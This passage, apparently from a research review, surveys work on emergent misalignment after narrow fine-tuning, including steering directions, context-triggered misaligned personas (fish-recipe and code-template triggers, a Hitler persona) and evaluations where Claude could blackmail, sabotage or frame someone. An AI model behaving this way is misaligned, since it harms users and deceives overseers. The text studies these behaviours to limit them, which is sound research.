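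Chen and colleagues also proposed adding a trait direction, such as the one for evil, to the model's activations during training and removing it afterwards. The added direction already makes the harmful examples more likely, so the weights don't have to move as far towards evil. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented emergent misalignment very well in ordinary fine-tuning, but also reduced the narrow harmful behaviour. With reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all.

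Nadaf found a similar trade-off. Nadaf took one unmodified model and, for each of four unrelated subjects, extracted four directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. The four sets overlapped far more than random sets would. Adding these directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In that model, the narrow and broad behaviours seem to depend on the same internal structure.

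### Spread that depends on distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on harmful data tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further from that data. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 real user prompts were from the average for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the answers after training. They reject the idea that the model simply becomes an evil character.

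This resembles ROME, which changes a layer's output more for subjects whose keys overlap with the edited subject's. It also gives developers a way to predict where damage will occur. But the correlation may overstate how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

They also compared this training with prompting the original model to be evil. If fine-tuning had produced the same general character as the prompt, both models should have shown a similar pattern. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75, compared with −0.08 for the evil prompt. But the correlation with the prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, it was almost the same as after training.

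A stronger objection is that the supposed direction for evil may depend on the training data. Li and colleagues trained Olmo on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers were then misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in another copy, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

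These results rule out a single mechanism for misalignment that works the same way after all harmful training. They are compatible with characters that appear only in certain contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues observed directly when they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmful only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

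They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Asking for the answer in a code template raised the rate to 25%. A locality test on standard questions would have missed almost all of this misalignment. To test whether a change has stayed narrow, researchers need prompts that share the training data's format or subject, as well as questions on distant topics.

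### Explaining the bad behaviour during training

The legitimate requests in the original control suggest that giving the model an explanation for the unwanted behaviour could limit the spread. In inoculation prompting, researchers train the model on examples that include an instruction to behave that way, then omit the instruction when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tested this with harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

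They then trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on the unpopular tastes, each time with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious. When tested without the prompt, these models kept the narrow behaviour but showed much less emergent misalignment than models trained without the prompt. A prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws didn't help, so the prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour.

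Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In standard training, the push on the score of a correct next token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls by about 90%. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to limit it better afterwards. An instruction that is too strong can reduce the trait below its original level.

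Inoculation can also leave the behaviour dependent on the prompt. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious instruction, the model gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions, such as one asking it to be as truth-seeking as possible. In another experiment, the training data gave the assistant Hitler's tastes and biography, and the inoculation prompt asked for an unexpected character. Most of the resulting models almost never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt, and often even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

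Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters but less well in one with 7 billion, and that it weakened the narrow behaviour that Tan and colleagues had preserved. Inoculation can make a change more local, but the result depends on the model and on the prompts that users later write.

### Good dispositions spread too

The same tendency to generalize can be useful. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on good answers in some safety categories also made a model safer in categories absent from the training data. Generalization can also affect a model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on one narrow stance produced a broader ideology.

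The largest test of training good dispositions comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on only the normal data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

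In a stricter version, the special 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, most strikingly in programming, where its score for not cheating on impossible tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations as in the main experiment but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of the ten main tests improved significantly, so the content of the conversations doesn't explain the main experiment's gains.

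As a side effect, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The extra refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the new model also did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where both models answered.

Good training may also make a later harmful change more local. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

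| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial traits trained first |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medicine, as intended, but the harm spread to other behaviour much less in the model with beneficial traits. Those traits seem to have become more entrenched. The comparison doesn't show that the traits themselves limited the spread, because any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Earlier training on good material did not give similar protection in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where models trained on many extra texts about well-behaved AI still developed emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning.

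### Training on reasons as well as examples

Examples of an action don't establish its purpose, so the same insecure code could teach malice or helpfulness. Training on reasons can reduce that ambiguity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional situations in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

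The model originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the conduct, the rate fell to about 3%. The examples with reasons may have been better in other ways, because Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions when it wrote them.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, but had nothing to gain and took no action. This training worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, and led to less misconduct in a broader assessment. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so advice alone was not enough. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment,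 Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also finds that reasons help behaviour generalize in models with only four billion parameters. One of its tests was whether a rule about putting answers in a box would transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

The reason a model is given for a behaviour can determine where that behaviour spreads as well as how far. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and the models learned different values from them. Anthropic reports that each model had first been trained on documents that gave a different reason for the preferences, and that each then applied its own reason to art, transport and political opinions. Training on the documents without the cheese examples had a weaker effect. An editor could use such documents to supply the reasons that a triple leaves out.
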